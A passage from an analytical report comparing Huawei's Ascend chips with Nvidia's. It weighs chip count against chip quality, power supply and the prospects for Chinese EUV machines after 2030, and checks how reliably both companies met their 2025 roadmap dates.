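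ChinaTalk objects that many weak chips are worse than fewer strong ones, even when their total speed is equal. It compares two imaginary countries, each with the equivalent of 2 million H100s. One has about 1.55 million chips, many recent, and the other has about 7 million, mostly old. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train the next generation of leading models, because older chips don't support the newest number formats, have slower memory and depend more on communication between chips.

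The point about communication is the most convincing, because splitting a model over more chips means sending more of its data over the slower links between them. Eight B200s can read 64 TB/s from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 TB/s with each other.

The point about memory is weaker for Huawei's newest chips. It takes 17.5 Ascend 950DTs to match one Rubin at FP4, and together they have 70 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 3.6 times the Rubin's. The 950DT also supports low-precision formats, unlike the older chips in ChinaTalk's example.

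Huang's argument would be stronger if US companies couldn't power the chips they bought. Live Trading News, which thinks energy will decide the contest, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that US data centres will be about 49 GW short of the power they need by 2028. But Live Trading News also estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. China's extra power will therefore matter little until the country has many more chips.

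### Could China overtake after 2030?

The argument for China overtaking the US after 2030 relies on this power and on domestic EUV machines. EUV could raise the performance of Huawei's chips and the number it can make. Huawei's position in 2019 shows that it can compete when it has access to leading manufacturing. Catching up in transistor density may also get easier, since each new TSMC process now increases density by relatively little.

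Timing is the main problem. A Chinese EUV machine would probably not reach full production until 2030–2033, and SMIC would then need time to develop processes that use it fully. If SMIC matched the density of TSMC's N3E, about 215 MTr/mm², two stacked layers would reach 430 MTr/mm², below the 500 that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia's Feynman in 2028. A third layer would take Huawei past Feynman, but Nvidia could add layers too.

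Epoch AI accepts that Huawei may eventually catch up and lists four ways it could: stacking logic better than Nvidia, greatly improving its software, gaining access to a leading manufacturing process and making many more chips. These would also help Huawei overtake Nvidia, but there is too little evidence on any of them to justify predicting a date.

### How reliable the roadmaps have been

The next table compares the dates Huawei and Nvidia announced in 2025 with what has happened since. Huawei's dates come from Xu's speech that September.

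| Product | Date announced in 2025 | Outcome or latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | Samples in January; full-scale shipments expected in the second half of 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | First cluster running in November 2026 |
| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2027 (960DT) and third quarter (960PR) |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
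| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | Racks shipped by November 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra rack | 2027 | 2028, according to press reports |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | 2028, or 2029–2030 according to one press report |

Huawei has roughly kept to its dates so far, but it can describe chips as available before they ship at full scale. The 950PR was in production in the first quarter, yet Tom's Hardware reported in May that full-scale shipments would start only in the second half of the year. In September, Huawei claimed that its Ascend 950 systems were already in large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to open a cloud service based on these systems in China on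 30 September and abroad on 30 November.

ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster of 950DTs began running only in mid-November. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 chips at the September price. The full Atlas 950 system, also due in the fourth quarter, has 8,192 chips.

Huawei may also have scaled back its next system. In 2025 Xu promised an Atlas 960 with up to 15,488 chips, but the one Huawei announced in September 2026 has 4,096. Analyst Rui Ma noticed the difference, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). Tom's Hardware still lists the larger system, so the smaller one may be an additional version rather than a replacement.

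Nvidia delivered Rubin on time, with less memory bandwidth than it had promised in early 2026 but more than it had originally planned. Its record on Rubin Ultra is worse. A forecast that assumes Nvidia and Huawei will both deliver what their roadmaps promise could therefore overstate Nvidia's lead in 2027. For 2029 and 2030, it could overstate or understate the lead, because Huawei hasn't yet shipped any of the chips it has brought forward, the first of which will be the 960DT.

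Forecasters have also underestimated how many chips Huawei could make. In its most aggressive scenario, the Council on Foreign Relations assumed Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many, though many contained foreign parts. The Council was still about right that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 in that scenario, since Epoch AI's estimate is only slightly lower.

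Older predictions have a mixed record. In 2024 Xu predicted that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for "a relatively long time". He has been right so far, but he didn't say when the lag would end. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren announced the BR100, whose 16-bit speed of 1,024 teraFLOP/s was slightly above the H100's 989. Export restrictions then cut Biren off from TSMC, and the chip never went into large-scale production. Blablová and Rahman's list of leading chips for 2025 included an Ascend 920, which Huawei reportedly planned to launch that year. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap omitted the 920 and went from the 910C to the 950.
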